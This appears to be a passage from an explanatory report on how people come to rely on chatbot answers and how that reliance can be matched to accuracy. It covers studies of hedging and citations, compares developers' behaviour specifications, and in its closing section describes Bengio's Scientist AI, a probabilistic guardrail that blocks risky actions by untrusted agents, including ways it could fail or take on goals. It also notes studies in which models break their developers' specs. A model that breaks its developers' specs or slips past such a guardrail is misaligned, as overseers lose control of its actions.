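*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson, 2025) tested three ways to reduce overreliance on a language model's advice in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated quantities in images. They answered each question alone, saw the model's advice, and answered again. Some of the advice came with a disclaimer, some had its uncertain parts highlighted, and some left out the final answer so that people had to work it out from the explanation. These changes reduced overreliance but generally didn't make people better at judging when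 to follow the advice. In some conditions, people became more confident after making the wrong choice.

Expressing doubt in the answer itself has worked better. In *"I'm Not Sure, But…"* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions, with or without answers from a fictitious AI search engine. When the system used phrases like "I'm not sure, but…", participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They seem to have improved because they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but…" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

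The benefit of hedging depends on how often the system is wrong and whether it hedges on the answers it gets wrong. If a chatbot is right 98 per cent of the time and hedges at random, nearly every answer that people reject because of a hedge will be correct. Hedging also can't help when a model gives a wrong answer without any sign of doubt, as happened with three-quarters of the wrong answers in *Wrong with Confidence*.

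*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) identifies one likely reason why models hedge so little. In the human preference data that developers use in post-training, raters were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. A developer who follows those preferences will therefore teach the model to sound sure, even though Kim's experiment suggests that users would sometimes be more accurate if it sounded less sure.

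### Do sources help?

Links to sources let people check an answer, but they can also make it look as though somebody has already checked it. Kim and colleagues tested sources in a second experiment with 308 people, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones.

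Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, found a less encouraging effect. People trusted answers more when they included citations, even random ones, but trusted them less after checking the citations. One of the two studies recorded which answers people accepted, while the other measured how much people trusted them. Together they suggest that sources protect people who read them but may mislead people who only notice them. In the European broadcasters' 2025 test, almost a third of news answers had serious sourcing problems, so people who don't read the sources could easily be misled.

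A more forceful approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people decide for themselves first, wait for the AI's advice, or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced it most, so a company that wants satisfied users has little commercial reason to adopt them.

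### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which it revised several times in 2025. Anthropic published the current version of its constitution for Claude in January 2026. Both companies use these documents in training, but a model can still fail to follow them.

| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
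|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Express doubt when it matters to the user's decision, with more caution when the stakes are high | Hold calibrated beliefs, and convey neither more nor less confidence than the model has |
| Honesty | Don't mislead users by default, whether through false statements or by leaving out important facts | Hold a stricter standard than many people do, which rules out even white lies |
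| Independent judgement | Help users reach their own decisions, and never steer them to serve an agenda of the model's own | Encourage independent thinking, and be wary of promoting the model's own views |

The Model Spec also ranks possible responses to a question, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. By contrast, the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticised give a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score. The ranking also discourages a model from hedging everything, because a hedge makes a right answer less useful.

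Anthropic's constitution focuses more on society as a whole. Claude talks to so many people that nudging them all towards its own opinions could have much more influence than one person doing the same. The constitution also accepts that people can reasonably rely on a good doctor or an encyclopaedia without checking everything, as long as their trust depends on whether the source is reliable. Matching trust to reliability is a more realistic goal than asking users to verify every answer, but it requires reliability figures that most users don't have.

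Researchers have begun to measure whether models comply with such documents. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' own guidelines. It used language models as judges, including the developers' own, and found compliance gaps of up to 20 per cent. If a company's model judges that another of its models has broken the company's rules, at least one of them has misapplied the rules or the rules are unclear.

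Some failures come from the documents themselves. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that forced models to choose between competing values, such as helpfulness and caution. Twelve leading models gave very different responses to over 70,000 of them. OpenAI's models were 5 to 13 times as likely to all break the company's Model Spec on the requests where the twelve models disagreed most. The researchers deliberately chose hard cases, so these results don't show how often models break the rules in ordinary conversations. Neither study focused on calibration, and the models they tested are now old.

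### Narrower tools instead of chatbots

Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* that the chatbot is the wrong design, because a single fluent answer hides the alternatives and doesn't invite users to dispute it. They want more tools that each do one defined job, with controls that suit it, such as sliders, simulations and structured search forms. For example, a borrower could move a slider for the size of a loan and see how the estimated risk changes. The user would still have to define the problem and interpret the result.

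A few experiments support this for structured tasks. In *Mind the Style* (2026), people did a map navigation task better without a chatbot called NAVI than with it, because the map already showed what they needed. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025) tested a system that builds a small interactive page for each request, and found clear advantages over chat for structured or information-heavy tasks. But building a page could take several minutes, and the system built one even when a sentence would have been enough.

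Narrow tools might also be cheaper. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) argues that most agents use only a small part of a large model's abilities, so a small model trained for the job would be enough. The paper also considers the opposing view that a large model does narrow tasks better because it understands language and the world more broadly. Comet, Epic's general model of medical histories, gives that view some support because it matched or beat most of the models its makers had trained for single tasks.

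Narrow tools are easier to test than chatbots, but people relied on two of them, Workado's detector and the first Epic sepsis model, before anyone had published an independent test.

The other objection is that people like being able to ask anything. Someone with an unfamiliar problem may not know which specialised tool to look for, and Ghosh and colleagues accept that conversation helps some disabled people and language learners. They oppose making chatbots the default for everything, and their remedies include better chatbots.

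Chatbots may also become reliable enough to weaken the case for replacing them. *Arvind Narayanan says chatbots could become a 'truth oracle'* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Narayanan, usually a critic of inflated claims, thinks they could become a default source of facts within a decade as they use search and other tools more. He compares this to Wikipedia, which many people distrusted at first. He doesn't think the change is inevitable or necessarily desirable.

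*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) makes a less drastic proposal, which is to keep the chatbot but have it show answers from several personas at once. Each persona would have a different perspective or expertise, so users would have to compare their answers. The team hasn't tested this on users. It might help someone deciding whether to change jobs, but all the personas would usually run on the same model. If that model gets a fact wrong, they may all repeat the error, and a user could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

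### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to change what AI systems are trained to do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", similar to Bostrom's oracle, that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals in it. In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it.

The system would have two parts. One would generate theories to explain the available data, and the other would use them to answer questions. It would give each theory a weight according to how well it fitted the evidence and how simple it was, then average the theories' answers:

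P(answer) = sum over all theories of P(theory given the data) × P(answer given the theory)

Suppose an AI agent proposes to delete some old files, and Scientist AI is weighing two theories about them. The first, with a weight of 90 per cent, is that they are duplicates, so deleting them has a 1 per cent chance of causing serious harm. The second, with a weight of 10 per cent, is that they are the only copies, which raises the chance to 60 per cent. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6, or about 7 per cent, whereas a system that considered only the more probable theory would have reported 1 per cent.

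Bengio and colleagues want to use such estimates as a guardrail. If the company had set a limit of 5 per cent, the software would stop the agent from deleting the files. The agent could be an ordinary language model that nobody fully trusts, as long as Scientist AI checked each action first.

The design also distinguishes what people write from what is true. Scientist AI would treat a sentence in its training data as evidence that somebody wrote it, and then evaluate possible reasons why. If a false claim appears on thousands of web pages, people copying one another might be a good explanation.

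The 2025 paper is a research plan rather than a finished system, and its most obvious difficulty is the calculation. No computer can go through every possible theory, so a neural network would have to approximate the sum. The researchers expect the approximation to improve with more computing power, but it could still leave out the one theory that matters. Ordinary forecasts might not expose such an error. Checking a probability properly takes hundreds of similar cases, and it would be unacceptable to let hundreds of catastrophes happen to test a guardrail.

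The system might also develop goals. Yudkowsky's old objection applies, since planning which theories to investigate closely resembles pursuing a goal. Bengio and colleagues hope to avoid this by training the system only to match the correct probabilities, so that it gains nothing from influencing events. Even if that works, a user could repeatedly ask which action is most likely to make money and have other software carry it out. The combination would be an agent, even though the part answering the questions would not be.

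Competition may also discourage companies from selling a system that only estimates what would happen if somebody did a job, when they could sell an agent to do it. The guardrail partly addresses this because companies could keep their agents, but they would have to pay for a second system to check every action, and would lose some useful work when it blocked harmless ones. If the limit on the estimated probability of harm were 5 per cent, even a perfectly calibrated guardrail would block many actions that would have turned out fine. More than nine in ten of the actions it rated at 7 per cent, for example, would have been harmless.
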